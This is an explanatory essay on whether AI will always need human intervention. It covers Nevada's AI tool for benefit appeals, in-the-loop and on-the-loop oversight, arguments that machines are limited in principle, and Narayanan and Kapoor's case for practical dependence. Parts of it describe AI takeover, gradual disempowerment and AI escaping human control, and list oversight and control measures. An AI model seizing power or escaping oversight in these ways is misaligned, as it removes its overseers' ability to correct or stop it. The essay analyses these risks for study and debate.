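# Whether AI will always need human intervention, and the dystopian outcomes at stake

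## The claim that AI will always need people

Artificial intelligence (AI) is software that does mental work such as reading, writing, planning and deciding. People have long disagreed about whether it will one day do that work without them. Many expect AI to stay limited enough that someone must keep stepping in. Many of them find this reassuring, because people can correct or stop a system that depends on them, or refuse to serve it. Others expect AI to exceed human ability in nearly everything, and think people will then lose this protection. The dispute is therefore partly about what machines will be able to do, and partly about what keeps a society that relies on them from becoming a dystopia, in which most people live badly or without power and cannot change this.

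Nevada's employment agency is a small example. AP (2026) reported on March 10 that the agency was bringing in a Google-run AI tool to process appeals over unemployment benefits. According to the Nevada Independent's *Nevada will use AI for unemployment appeals. Some lawmakers are skeptical*, a state referee still holds a hearing and takes evidence for each appeal. Referees used to read the documents, look up the law and write the ruling themselves. Now the tool does this in as little as five minutes, and the referee must review and sign the result, which adds 10 to 30 minutes. Google's contract requires nine in ten rulings to be correct in the judgment of state workers. In tests on old appeals, the tool sometimes cited the wrong law or overlooked documents, faults that the agency's director says it has fixed. Other states are also adopting AI for benefits. Axios' *States are embracing AI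 to help manage safety-net programs* (2026) reports that Florida lawmakers have budgeted for an AI system that checks eligibility for food assistance.

Human intervention means that a person changes, stops or completes what an AI system does, as when the referee strikes out a wrong citation or declines to sign. Human oversight is the wider arrangement by which people monitor, audit, correct and can halt such systems. In Nevada it includes the tests on old appeals and the accuracy threshold as well as the signature. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) divides oversight into monitoring, which means comparing a system's behaviour with a benchmark or legal standard, and intervening. It adds that to intervene, an overseer must both understand that something is wrong and have enough control to act.

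The referee is a human in the loop, a person who must approve each decision before it takes effect. If the agency had instead let the tool send out rulings directly, with a supervisor who watched and could call one back, the supervisor would be a human on the loop. *Constitutive vs. Corrective* (Baum and Laux, 2026) compares the person in the loop to a gate and the person on the loop to a switch. No ruling goes out if the referee does nothing, whereas all of them go out if the supervisor does nothing. Others use the terms more loosely. The European Union's 2019 ethics guidelines, as *Human Agency and Oversight* presents them, define "in the loop" as the capability for human intervention in every decision, which would cover an official who can step in but doesn't have to.

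A signature can be a gate in this sense even if the signer gives it no thought. Baum and Laux count a person whose sign-off is mandatory as "in the loop," however routine the sign-off becomes. They reserve "oversight," in its legal sense, for people who are also prepared and able to intervene effectively. Bryan Driscoll, a human resources consultant, predicts in The Nevada Independent's *Wrong answers, faster* that the Nevada review will become a formality, because a referee who keeps rejecting drafts slows down a process the agency designed to be fast.

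### Cannot, will not, should not

Technology leaders like to promise that there "will — and must — always be" humans in the loop, as Axios' *"Humans in the loop" make AI work, for now* put it in March 2025. This promise combines a forecast ("will") with a demand ("must"), and behind both is often a belief that AI could never do without people. Each of these three claims needs different evidence.

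One claim is that AI will always need people because the work requires some ability, perhaps understanding or moral judgement, that no machine could have, however much engineers improve it. Establishing this takes an argument about what machines are, because a list of present failures cannot show that the limitation is permanent.

A more modest claim is that AI could in principle do without people, but that errors, costs and slow-moving institutions keep them at work in practice. The computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor (2025), in *AI as Normal Technology*, compare AI with electricity and the internet, and present their thesis as a description of current AI, a prediction and a prescription. Their prediction covers only the "foreseeable future". *Economic Policy Challenges for the Age of AI* (2024) considers reasons why human work might survive even after machines can do every task better.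 One is that alignment, the effort to make AI act in accordance with human values and intentions, may need people as an outside reference point, since AI that supervised other AI could drift. The paper concludes that many of these reasons are temporary.

The remaining claim is that people should not let AI operate without them. The union that represents Nevada's state workers said AI "should never be used to replace" their judgement. European law takes the same position. *Article 14*, the human oversight provision of the EU's AI Act, requires providers to design high-risk systems so that the people overseeing them can disregard, override or reverse an output, and can bring the system to a safe halt. Advances in AI's ability cannot refute this claim, because someone may hold it even where the machine decides better. The claim also gives no basis for predicting that people will stay involved,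 since people often fail to do what they should.

Writers slide from saying that AI cannot yet do something to saying that it will always need people, without noticing the change. One example is MIT Sloan Management Review's *What Machines Can't Do (Yet) in Real Work Settings*, an article from about 2022 that draws on 30 case studies. It describes an insurer's system that could not yet tell whether an applicant took an anti-nausea drug because of chemotherapy or because of pregnancy. It also quotes a bank manager who said there would always be a need for people, because judging what is suspicious has a subjective element, and it states that "only humans" can identify which decisions need making. The insurer's example concerns one system at one date, while the other two claims are much broader but rest on much the same evidence. The article does acknowledge that a reader in 2032 might find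 its list quaint.

### The safeguard argument

The comfort that people draw from AI's limits rests on an inference, the safeguard argument, which has four steps:

1. AI stays limited.
2. So people stay necessary.
3. People who are necessary can notice bad uses of AI and refuse to go along with them.
4. So their refusal blocks dystopian outcomes.

The outcomes in question are of several kinds:

- AI takeover: AI systems gain decisive power against the will of the people they should serve.
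- Gradual disempowerment: people lose influence step by step as institutions stop depending on them, without any single seizure of power.
- Rule by a few: a small group uses AI in place of the officials, soldiers and workers whose cooperation it would otherwise need.
- Mass harm through misuse: someone uses AI for an attack, for example with a new biological weapon.
- Automated injustice: offices use AI to deny people money, work or liberty wrongly and on a large scale.

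Any of these could end in lock-in, a state of affairs that has become practically impossible to reverse.

The popular form of the argument is weak. IAPP's *EU AI Act shines light on human oversight needs* quotes a speaker who complains that too many people treat oversight as a "panacea" and stop worrying once somebody looks over the output. A much better version comes from people who fear the worst. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that economies and states serve human interests as well as they do partly because people act deliberately, such as by voting and choosing what to buy. These systems also depend on human labour and thought, so they have to keep people alive and more or less willing. Even the regimes that committed history's worst crimes relied on people, which left those people some influence and made the regimes liable to collapse when they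 failed to meet basic needs. The paper accepts that being needed protects people, but it rejects the premise that AI stays limited and concludes that the protection is about to weaken.

None of the three claims is enough on its own to establish step 4. The claim that AI cannot do without people would make step 1 permanent, but it supports step 2 only if organisations need the ability that AI lacks. The claim that AI will not do without people in practice supports steps 1 and 2 for as long as the practical obstacles last. The claim that people should not let AI do without them has no bearing on step 1, but a law that enacts it can secure step 2 by making a human signature compulsory, whether or not the machine needs one. A law like Article 14 is also meant to secure step 3, since it requires that people have the means to override and stop the machine.

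Each step can fail even if the others hold. For example, AI can have limits without needing people. A tool that gets one in ten rulings wrong could run without a human referee if the state tolerated the errors or relied on claimants to complain. An organisation keeps a checker when mistakes cost it more than the checker does, but those mistakes often harm people other than the ones paying for the checks.

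A system can also need people without giving them the power to refuse. *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025), published by the European Data Protection Supervisor, the data protection authority for the EU's own institutions, draws on earlier research to set out four conditions for effective oversight: the overseer needs a means of intervening, relevant information, real freedom to override, and intentions that fit the role. Between 2014 and 2019, Polish job centres used an algorithm that sorted unemployed people into three categories of support. Advisers had formal authority to change its decisions, but they were overloaded and poorly trained, and some local managers discouraged or forbade changes. The system needed the advisers in the sense that they had a place in the procedure, but it could operate without their disagreement. An institution may also need some people and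 harm others. Nevada's new procedure, for example, requires a referee but does not depend on the claimant's goodwill.

Other people could refuse but do not want to. The EDPS describes an experiment with 1,400 professionals in hiring and lending, some of whom received recommendations from an AI system designed to reduce bias and others from one that was not. The investigators found no tendency to follow the fair recommendations over the unfair ones, and employees tended to put the company's interests ahead of fairness. This is one study in two fields, but it casts some doubt on step 4, which assumes that the people overseeing an AI system will act in the interests of the people it affects.

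Dystopia would not necessarily follow if AI stopped needing people. AI with the same goals as people might still treat them well, and institutions might restrain AI with different goals. *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry* (2026) presents a model in which institutions suffice only while the AI's dependence on humans and its losses from conflict together exceed the share that humans need. In that model, high enough losses from conflict could make up for the AI no longer depending on humans.

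### Two reasons for stepping in

So far "AI needs people" has covered two situations. A person may step in because the system can't do the job, or because a capable system pursues the wrong aim or serves the wrong person. The list of overseers' tasks that Gaube and colleagues give includes some for the first situation (detecting inaccurate outputs and recognising failures) and some for the second (spotting malicious manipulation and making judgements about fairness). According to Inside Privacy's *International AI Safety Report 2026 Examines AI Capabilities, Risks, and Safeguards*, the International AI Safety Report of February 2026 draws a similar line, treating unreliable systems separately from systems that operate outside anyone's control.

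Capability is what a system can do at its best on a given kind of task, and a single success is enough to show it. Passing a test shows capability at that test, which may differ from the job. In slides for a World Bank conference, Narayanan notes that AI can pass the bar exam but that lawyers do not spend their days answering bar exam questions.

Reliability is how consistently a system succeeds at tasks it is capable of doing. If its errors fell at random, a tool that just met Nevada's 90 percent threshold would get twenty rulings in a row right about 12 percent of the time (0.9^20). At 99 percent accuracy, it would do so about 82 percent of the time. The nine-point gain therefore reduces the work left for the checker. The safety report found that no combination of current methods removes failures entirely.

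Performance is jagged when a system is far above human level on some tasks and below it on others that look similar or easier. *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks* (AAP, 2026), the report's announcement, applies the term to systems that reached gold-medal standard on International Mathematical Olympiad questions in 2025 but still failed at some seemingly simple tasks. Jaggedness makes checking harder because a reviewer cannot assume that a system that did excellent work on one file will get a simpler one right.

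Better AI removes the reasons for stepping in that come from its lack of ability, but it can strengthen the others. Suppose the Nevada tool never misquoted a statute, but someone had set it to refuse every claim for which the law offered a pretext. Each improvement would then make its refusals better argued and harder to overturn. A less capable version would do less damage, and people would notice the problem sooner.

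This matters for the safeguard argument because its first step concerns only AI's ability, which developers are working to improve. Regulators want them to. EDPS's *Checklist on human intervention on automated decision-making (ADM)* (2026) advises that a system that needs frequent human intervention to work properly should not be used until its makers have dealt with the risks. That is sound advice for a benefits office, but it means that engineers see the dependence people find reassuring as a set of defects. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) also revives the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge's 1983 point that the more an automated system does, the more its operators lose the skill and awareness they need to take over. People who no longer have to correct a system's mistakes may therefore be out of practice when they have to oppose its purpose.

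### Four positions

Views on whether AI will always need people fall roughly into four camps, though some people belong to more than one. The first holds that machines lack something essential to human thought or judgement and always will, so AI can never fully replace people. The second, which includes Narayanan and Kapoor, holds that AI could in theory do far more but will depend on people for the foreseeable future, because things happen slowly in the real world and errors there can have serious consequences. The third holds that people should keep the final say over certain decisions even where AI would decide better. The fourth holds that AI will eventually stop needing human help, and that people will then lose whatever protection that need gave them. *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI* (2026) makes a conditional version of this argument, in which AI systems have a reason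 to stay aligned while they rely on people to restore them after failures, but that reason weakens as they become more autonomous.

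## The view that machines are limited in principle

People who hold that AI can never fully replace human beings have tried to prove it from mathematics, the nature of skill and theories of the brain. Their arguments support the safeguard argument only if they establish a limit that machines have and people lack, because a person with the same limit couldn't make up for the machine's by stepping in. The limit must also affect what machines do. If a machine wrote flawless rulings on unemployment appeals without understanding them, Nevada would have no practical need for a referee to correct it.

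### Turing and the things machines will never do

Many of these arguments are as old as the electronic computer. In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, Turing (1950) replaced the question of whether machines can think with a game in which a machine tries to pass for a person in typed conversation, and then answered nine objections. He called one group of these "arguments from various disabilities", in which the critic grants that machines can do a good deal but insists that no machine will ever do X. His examples of X include being kind, having a sense of humour, telling right from wrong, learning from experience, enjoying strawberries and cream, and doing something really new.

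He replied that critics seldom offer any support for such statements. They have seen thousands of machines, nearly all built for one narrow purpose, and they assume that all machines must share the same failings. Some items on the list also rest on a confusion. People who say that a machine cannot make mistakes are thinking of mechanical faults, but a machine that works perfectly can still draw a false conclusion from its evidence. These points do not show that machines will do X.

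Turing also noticed that explaining how a machine could do one of these things impresses hardly anyone, because people think the method "really rather base". Later writers gave the name "AI effect" to this habit of no longer counting something as intelligence once a machine can do it. In *Gödel, Escher, Bach* (1979), the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter guessed that any program able to beat everyone at chess would have to be generally intelligent. IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997 and could do almost nothing else. It was reasonable to conclude that chess doesn't require general intelligence. But if people revise the definition of intelligence after every success, no achievement by a machine could disprove the claim that machines lack it, and the claim is useless for predicting which jobs will still need people.

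### The argument from Gödel's theorem

The British philosopher J. R. Lucas wanted to prove that machines are limited in principle. He started from a theorem that the logician Kurt Gödel published in 1931 about formal systems, which consist of fixed axioms and fixed rules for deriving further statements from them. Gödel showed that if such a system is consistent (it never proves a contradiction) and strong enough for simple arithmetic, there is a true statement it cannot prove. He constructed a statement that amounts to "This statement cannot be proved in this system." If the system proved the statement, it would contradict itself. A consistent system therefore cannot prove the statement, which makes the statement true.

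Lucas (1961), in *Minds, Machines and Goedel*, drew a conclusion about minds:

1. A machine works by definite rules, so the truths it can produce correspond to the theorems of some formal system.
2. If the machine is consistent and can do arithmetic, there is a Gödel statement that it cannot produce as true.
3. A person who follows Gödel's reasoning can see that this statement is true.
4. The person can therefore do something that the machine cannot, so the machine is not an adequate model of the person's mind.
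5. The same goes for any other machine that anyone proposes, so no machine is an adequate model of the mind.

Lucas argues that adding the missing statement as an axiom does not repair the machine, because it produces a different machine with a Gödel statement of its own. Programming the machine to keep adding such statements forever does not help either, because a finite rule must generate the additions, and Gödel's method applies to the system that includes the rule.

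The physicist Roger Penrose revived Lucas's argument in *The Emperor's New Mind* (1989) and tightened it in *Shadows of the Mind* (1994). The argument assumes that all the methods by which mathematicians establish that a computation will never stop amount to a single procedure, and that they know this procedure never errs. Penrose then constructs a computation that never stops, although the procedure cannot establish this. Anyone who knows that the procedure never errs can work out that the computation never stops, so the procedure must leave out something mathematicians can do. Penrose inferred that their insight is not computation and looked for its source in undiscovered physics in the brain. Against Professional Philosophy's *Mind, Mechanism, and Materialism* (2025) still cites Lucas and Penrose in its case against the theory that the mind is a computer. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's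 *The Lucas-Penrose Argument about Gödel's Theorem* points out that if they are right, nobody could build a machine with all human cognitive abilities, even in principle.

The standard reply disputes Lucas's step 3. A person can see only that the statement is true if the system is consistent. To assert the statement outright, the person has to know that the system is consistent, and by Gödel's second theorem, a consistent system of this kind cannot prove its own consistency. A person may have good grounds from outside a small system for believing it is consistent, but nobody has such grounds for a system as complicated as a human mind, and people cannot be certain that their own reasoning is sound. Panigrahy and Sharan (2025), in *Limitations on Accurate, Trusted, Human-Level Reasoning*, identify this as a core objection to both versions.

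Lucas knew this objection from the philosopher Hilary Putnam, who had suggested to him that people might be inconsistent machines. Lucas replied that people contradict themselves by mistake and withdraw one of the two claims when they notice, whereas an inconsistent system can prove anything. He added that people must assume their own consistency to think at all. This describes sane people well enough, but people can assume they are consistent without knowing it. His own example weakens his case, because naive set theory seemed to be common sense until logicians found a contradiction in it. Penrose's version has a similar weakness, since mathematicians might follow a procedure that never errs without being able to know this. The philosopher David Chalmers went further in 1995, arguing that the assumption that we know our own reasoning to be sound leads to a contradiction by itself, whether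 or not minds are machines.

People also seem to have the same kind of blind spot. In a 1962 reply with the same main title as Lucas's paper, *Minds, Machines and Godel*, C. H. Whiteley called the argument "a kind of logical conjuring-trick". He offered a sentence to the effect that Lucas cannot consistently assert this very sentence, which everyone else can assert without trouble. Turing had already remarked that critics merely state, "without any sort of proof", that the human intellect is free of such limits.

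Even if Lucas's argument worked, it would give little reason to think that people will stay necessary. He calls the question that defeats the machine "rather niggling", and he allows that a machine may outdo the human mind in nearly every other respect. The AI systems that proved famous open conjectures in 2026 also have Gödel statements, provided they are consistent, and this did not prevent the proofs. Lucas also accepts that a sufficiently complicated artefact might one day answer Gödel's question correctly. He would then say that it was no longer a machine "within the meaning of the act" and that its makers had created a mind. This distinction would not matter to an employer choosing between the artefact and a human worker.

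### No general method for checking programs

The same kind of self-reference produces a limit that matters more in practice. Turing proved in 1936 that no program can determine, for every program and input, whether the program will eventually halt. If a checker that could do this existed, a programmer could write a program that runs the checker on its own code, then loops forever if the checker predicts a halt and halts if it predicts the reverse. The checker would be wrong either way, so it cannot exist. Rice's theorem extends the result to every property of a program's behaviour that some programs have and others lack, including whether the program ever enters a harmful state.

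The same limit applies to human overseers. If an inspector had a step-by-step method for certifying any program as safe, a programmer could turn the method into software, and Turing's proof would apply to it. The inspector could avoid the limit only through insight that follows no method, and Lucas and Penrose failed to establish that humans have such insight.

Panigrahy and Sharan make the best recent attempt to find a difference between people and machines here. They call an AI system accurate if it never gives a wrong answer, though it may say "don't know". It is trusted if some group of people assumes it is accurate. It reasons at human level if it has at least some chance of solving each problem for which a human has a provably correct solution. They prove that no system can have all three properties.

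The proof uses a program that takes as inputs another program, P, and a record of the AI's reasoning about P. If the record is genuine and ends with the conclusion that P always halts, the program runs P on those same inputs and returns an output different from P's. Otherwise it stops at once. If the AI is accurate, this program always halts, because it runs P only when P halts. But the AI can never conclude this, because if it did, someone could give the program a copy of itself and the record of that reasoning, and the program would have to return an output different from its own. People who trust the AI can therefore prove something that the AI cannot conclude.

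The people in this proof have an advantage because they assume the AI is accurate, and a second AI system that made the same assumption could give the same proof. Panigrahy and Sharan do not claim that human reasoning is superior in general, and they point out that a system with this limit could still solve a vast number of interesting problems. They also show that the limit still applies when programs have a deadline. For any number of steps T, a short argument can show that a certain program will not halt within T steps, but an accurate AI has to answer "don't know" about that program unless the AI itself runs for nearly T steps.

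Undecidability therefore gives no reason to think that machines will need people. If anything, it weakens the third step of the safeguard argument, in which people are supposed to notice what an AI system is doing wrong. Engineers can still verify particular programs, especially those designed for verification. Neural networks, which make up most current AI, are harder to verify because training shapes them and nobody writes out their reasoning. Researchers can observe and alter every part of a network, and many believe this access is a shortcut to understanding it and making it safe. *Complexity-Theoretic Limits on the Promises of Artificial Neural Network Reverse-Engineering* treats that belief as folklore.

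### Dreyfus and skill without rules

When the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus published *What Computers Can't Do* in 1972, most AI researchers were trying to write down human knowledge as facts and rules. Dreyfus thought this misdescribed expertise, because skilled people make little use of rules. A learner driver may change gear at a set speed, but an experienced driver responds to the sound of the engine and the slope of the road, and drives worse when made to think about rules. Rules also need interpreting. If a second rule tells us when to apply the first, we need a third to tell us when to apply the second, and so on without end. Dreyfus argued that the regress stops in people because they have bodies, needs and an upbringing, which make some features of a situation stand out as relevant before any reasoning starts. A computer, in his view, has only a store of facts, and someone has to tell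 it which ones matter.

Turing had considered a simpler version, which he called the argument from informality of behaviour. It holds that people cannot be machines because no set of rules could tell a person what to do in every conceivable circumstance. He answered by distinguishing rules of conduct, such as "stop at a red light", from laws of behaviour, such as the law that a person will squeak if you pinch them. Someone may follow no complete set of rules of conduct and still have a brain that works according to laws of behaviour. Similarly, a machine can follow exact instructions for its arithmetic without containing any rules about driving.

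During a neural network's training, a program adjusts millions or billions of numbers until the network's outputs fit the examples, and no engineer writes down the rules of grammar or driving. Dreyfus was largely right about the programs he attacked, but his original argument does not apply to the neural networks that replaced them. In the 1992 edition, *What Computers Still Can't Do*, he accepted that networks could learn without rules, but doubted that they would generalise from examples as people do unless they shared something like human bodies and needs.

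That doubt is about performance and concerns something that people have and present machines lack, so it is the kind of claim that could support a continuing need for people. But whether a network generalises well enough for a given job has to be tested. Dreyfus also did not show that engineers could never give a machine a body or find some other way to teach it what is relevant. Knowledge that workers never write down is a real obstacle for AI today, but it is a practical one and could shrink.

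### Landgrebe and Smith on complex systems

In *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World*, the mathematician and biochemist Jobst Landgrebe and the philosopher Barry Smith argue that AI equal to human intelligence is impossible. They say that human intelligence is a capability of a complex dynamic system, the brain and nervous system, and that nobody can model such systems mathematically in a form that a computer can run. Their argument applies to neural networks as much as to rule-based programs.

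A complex system, in Landgrebe and Smith's sense, has many parts that keep changing one another. Astral Codex Ten's *Your Book Review* gives the weather, the economy and turbulence as other examples. Landgrebe and Smith argue that training a network doesn't avoid the problem, even though nobody has to write equations for the brain. The network is itself a mathematical model, and it works only if the examples it learned from resemble the cases it will be used on. People keep producing new situations and new meanings, so no sample of past conversation represents the conversations to come. In the University at Buffalo's *New book co-written by UB philosopher claims AI will "never" rule the world* (2022), Smith says that overcoming the barrier would take a revolution in mathematics greater than the invention of the calculus. Simon (2023) explains in a review that the pair conclude machines will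 not master human language or social life.

Landgrebe and Smith's argument has weak points. Rapaport (2023), in *Is Artificial General Intelligence Impossible?*, objects that it shows only a practical impossibility with present mathematical techniques and does not rule out other kinds of theory. Saba, in *AI without Fear*, points to programs that run well on ordinary computers even though nobody can model their behaviour mathematically, so people can build things they cannot model.

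Modelling the brain is also different from matching what it does. Deep Blue beat Kasparov without a model of his nervous system, and people talk to one another without being able to model one another's brains. Landgrebe and Smith can answer that people are complex systems and computers are not, but they then need a further argument that only such a system can hold a conversation or run an office. To their credit, they do make a prediction about performance. Their book came out in August 2022, ChatGPT followed in November, and fluent conversation with a machine has since become ordinary. They could reply that fluency falls short of mastery, but unless they name something the machine fails to do, they would be repeating the AI effect.

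### Learning to be human-like from data

The most precise of these arguments is a theorem. In *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science*, van Rooij, Guest and colleagues (2024) grant that human thinking is a form of computation, so a machine could in principle do it. But they claim that producing such a machine by training it on data is intractable, meaning that the time and data required grow so fast with the complexity of the situations involved that no realistic amount would be enough.

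They imagine an engineer, Dr. Ingenia, who has error-free data on what people do in different situations and can use any learning method, including ones not yet invented. Ingenia has to find a program, below some maximum size, whose behaviour is human-like slightly more often than chance would make it. In symbols, s is a situation, A(s) is what the program does in it, B is the set of possible behaviours, and B_s is the set of those that a human might show in s. The program has to satisfy

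Pr[A(s) ∈ B_s] ≥ |B_s|/|B| + ε(n)

where n measures the complexity of the situations and ε(n) is a small margin that must not shrink too fast as n grows. If humans might show 5 of 100 possible behaviours, for example, random choice succeeds 5 percent of the time, and Ingenia needs only a little more. Ingenia does not even have to succeed every time, only with a probability that is not negligible.

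The proof relies on a puzzle that the computer scientist Shuichi Hirahara had shown to be intractable. The solver can draw samples from a source and must decide which of two cases holds: either a small, efficient program predicts the source perfectly, or no small program predicts it noticeably better than chance. If Ingenia had a fast learning method, the solver could quickly settle the puzzle by running it on the samples and checking whether the resulting program beat chance. Since no fast solution exists, van Rooij and colleagues conclude that Ingenia's method cannot exist either.

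They apply this to performance as well as to understanding. They write that AI systems must be wrong in exponentially many situations, however impressive the systems look, and that better models will still be "off by light-years". They say the same of separate abilities such as language and reasoning, so in their view building a mind piece by piece would not help.

Guerzhoy (2024), in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible*, identified the flaw in the proof. Ingenia's data are supposed to come from human behaviour, but the proof needs a method that works on data from any source that a computer can sample efficiently. Human behaviour is far more orderly than such sources have to be. Chess players, for instance, make legal moves. Earlier work had already shown that some sources are impossible to learn from, but it does not show that human behaviour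 is one of them.

Guerzhoy illustrates the problem by applying the proof to a different task. If we replace human behaviour with the labelling of photographs in ImageNet, a well-known image collection, every step goes through as before, and the proof would show that no machine can learn to label them, although machines learned to do so years ago. The proof would also rule out learning to tell dark images from light ones. Learning works in practice partly because of inductive bias, a built-in tendency to favour some patterns over others. Image-recognition networks have a design that suits the structure of natural images, so they don't have to search blindly.

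A defender might try to repair the proof by noting that people can carry out very complicated procedures, including some whose outputs nobody could learn to predict. Guerzhoy answers that people have limited working memory and usually carry out such procedures on paper, and that a learner who can see the written steps has a much easier task. He does not claim to have shown that human-like AI is achievable. A repaired proof would need a precise definition of "human-like" and a mathematical description of human behaviour, and nobody has either. *Taxonomizing Arguments for Language Model Skepticism* (2026) finds that a range of sceptical arguments share this problem, since results about the hardest possible cases do not show how hard typical cases are.

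Children are another difficulty for the theorem, since they acquire human thinking from relatively little data. The natural explanation is that evolution gave them a head start in the form of an inductive bias, and nothing in the theorem rules out a machine having one too. But evolution took far longer than any engineering project, so this does not show that engineers will find the right bias soon.

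Even a sound version of the theorem would be about how closely machines resemble people, but most employers want the work done well, however it gets done. A chess engine can win with moves no human would think of. Van Rooij and Guest, in a comparison reported by their university, Radboud, liken AI models to tide tables, which people used to predict the tides long before anyone knew what caused them. The comparison supports their view that an AI model does not explain the mind, but a good tide table still lets a captain bring a ship into port without an oceanographer's help.

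### Understanding and consciousness

The best-known argument about machine understanding comes from the philosopher John Searle, who in 1980 imagined a man who knows no Chinese, alone in a room with a rulebook for manipulating Chinese characters. People pass in questions, and by following the book he passes out answers as good as a native speaker's. Searle argued that the man understands none of it, and that a computer running a program is in the same position. Philosophers still dispute this, and some say that the man, book and room together understand Chinese. Whoever is right, Searle assumed that the answers were good, so his argument gives no reason to expect that people would ever have to correct them.

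Parts of the other arguments also remain plausible. Lucas thought that a conscious being can reflect on itself without needing an extra part to do the reflecting, and the technical problem with consistency in his argument does not refute this. Dreyfus may be right that nothing matters to a machine, because it has no needs. Van Rooij and colleagues may be right that a system can imitate human speech without being a good model of the mind. Someone can accept all of this and still expect machines to do nearly every job without help.

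Rapaport observes in *Will AI Succeed?* that there is no generally accepted proof that any part of thinking is beyond computation, whereas Turing's halting result is generally accepted. The question of performance remains open, because the lack of an impossibility proof doesn't show that engineers will succeed.

Consciousness could still affect who should decide. A claimant might feel wronged if a machine that cannot feel sympathy or guilt rejected her appeal, even if the ruling was legally correct. Her complaint is a reason to keep a human referee.

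## The view that AI will depend on people in practice

Someone can expect AI to keep needing people without believing that machines have a permanent limit. Narayanan and Kapoor make the fullest case for this in *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay published in April 2025 by the Knight First Amendment Institute, a research centre at Columbia University. They accept that AI's capabilities will probably keep rising indefinitely. But they expect its economic effects to take decades and people to remain in control in the meantime, because a new ability has to pass through products, workplaces and laws before it changes much.

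### Methods, products and adoption

Narayanan and Kapoor distinguish between inventing AI methods, building products, and adoption, in which people and organisations change how they work. Narayanan's World Bank slides illustrate these stages with programming. The large language model (LLM), the kind of program behind chatbots, is a method, and an AI code editor is a product. In early adoption, individuals use the editor to make simple apps. Different factors limit the speed of each stage, so methods can advance suddenly without changing the economy much.

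AI products take longer to develop where errors can cause serious harm, because developers cannot let a system learn by trial and error. Google DeepMind's AlphaZero taught itself chess in a few hours by playing against itself. Self-driving cars improved through a similar loop, in which better driving allowed more realistic tests and the tests supplied data for better driving. That took over two decades because safety limited how far each round could go beyond the last. Narayanan and Kapoor add that much of what an organisation knows exists only in its workers' heads, so developers may have to repeat the process in every sector and sometimes in every firm.

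Their example of a product that failed once it was adopted is a sepsis prediction tool made by Epic, a hospital software company. It looked accurate in internal tests, but in hospitals it missed two thirds of cases and gave doctors many false alarms. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, so its test results depended partly on somebody having already suspected an infection. Electricity shows how long adoption can take even when a technology works. Nearly 40 years after Edison's first central power station, electric motors had barely affected productivity statistics. Factory owners gained little until they rearranged whole buildings around production lines and changed how they hired and trained workers.

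Nevada's benefits agency fits this account only in part. Narayanan and Kapoor surveyed about 50 uses of prediction in decisions about individuals, such as bail or insurance, and found mostly statistical techniques that were decades old. Nevada, by contrast, began using generative AI for rulings on people's income less than four years after ChatGPT appeared, though it kept its referees and their hearings.

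### Power, and people who use AI

Narayanan and Kapoor think power, meaning the ability to change one's environment, matters more than intelligence, although much of the fear of AI is that it will become more intelligent than people. People today have much the same brains as their distant ancestors, but they can alter the planet's climate because they have better knowledge and tools. AI is one of these tools, so in their view AI should be compared with people who use AI, and an advance in AI can make both more powerful.

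This view leads Narayanan and Kapoor to a different plan for keeping control of AI. They describe the feared loss of control as two steps. Rising capability gives AI systems power, and that power lets them escape human control. People who expect superintelligence, meaning AI that outperforms the best humans at nearly all tasks, doubt that anyone can prevent the first step, so they try to make sure that powerful systems will have good aims. Narayanan and Kapoor instead want to keep very capable systems from acquiring much power.

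They accept that machines are far ahead in a few tasks where speed decides the result, and that in chess a human partner can hardly do better than defer to the machine. The chess example shows a gap in their argument. AI alone can never outperform a person who is free to copy its answers, but if that person adds nothing, an employer has no reason to keep paying them. Comparing AI with people who use it can therefore show that AI need not leave humanity as a whole behind, but not that any particular job will still need a person, since that depends on what the person adds.

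### Supervision as a job

Narayanan and Kapoor argue that people will add direction and control. As machines take over tasks, those tasks become cheap and people move to work that machines do not yet do. Before the Industrial Revolution most jobs were manual, whereas factory workers now monitor assembly lines, program robots and check quality. Narayanan and Kapoor expect a growing share of jobs to consist of supervising AI or specifying what it should do. They point out that anyone who has commissioned software knows how much effort it takes to say exactly what is wanted.

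They do not want a person to approve every action. That method, they argue, throws away most of the benefit of automation, so either the approver becomes a rubber stamp or a less careful competitor wins. They see it as one extreme form of human oversight and prefer others:

- Auditing: experts assess a system before release and at intervals afterwards.
- Monitoring: the operator watches for unexpected behaviour and calls in a person only when necessary.
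- Fail-safes and circuit breakers: a malfunctioning system falls back to a safe state, or stops automatically at a preset danger threshold.
- Redundancy and formal verification: engineers duplicate critical parts and prove mathematically that critical code meets its specification.
- Least privilege: a system gets only the access that its task requires.
- Reversible actions: designers make sure that people can undo what a system does.
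- Supervision by AI: simpler and more reliable systems check more capable ones, and some systems learn to pass risky or uncertain decisions to a person.

Several of these work with nobody present, and the last uses machines for part of the supervision. This counts against the prediction that supervision will occupy more and more people. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that AI is harder to follow and control when it carries out long tasks from end to end, and that the resulting risks will discourage firms from taking this too far.

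Narayanan and Kapoor's reply relies mainly on markets. They argue that poorly controlled AI would make too many errors to be worth buying, and cite self-driving cars as evidence. Waymo, the most cautious of four large developers, also became the most successful, while Cruise lost its licence and Uber had to sell its self-driving unit. But a car crash is public and easy to trace to a company, whereas a wrongly refused benefit claim may never come to light. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that firms in mining, meatpacking and other industries cut corners on safety until regulators made them bear the cost, and they want regulation to fill such gaps. They leave military AI out of their analysis, which is a serious omission for anyone relying on the safeguard argument, since soldiers are among the people whose refusal has mattered most.

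### The forecasting prediction

Narayanan and Kapoor make two testable predictions. One is that AI will not "meaningfully outperform trained humans" at forecasting geopolitical events such as elections, especially when the humans work in teams with simple software. They reason that such events are partly random, so no forecaster can eliminate all error, and that skilled people are already close to the minimum possible error.

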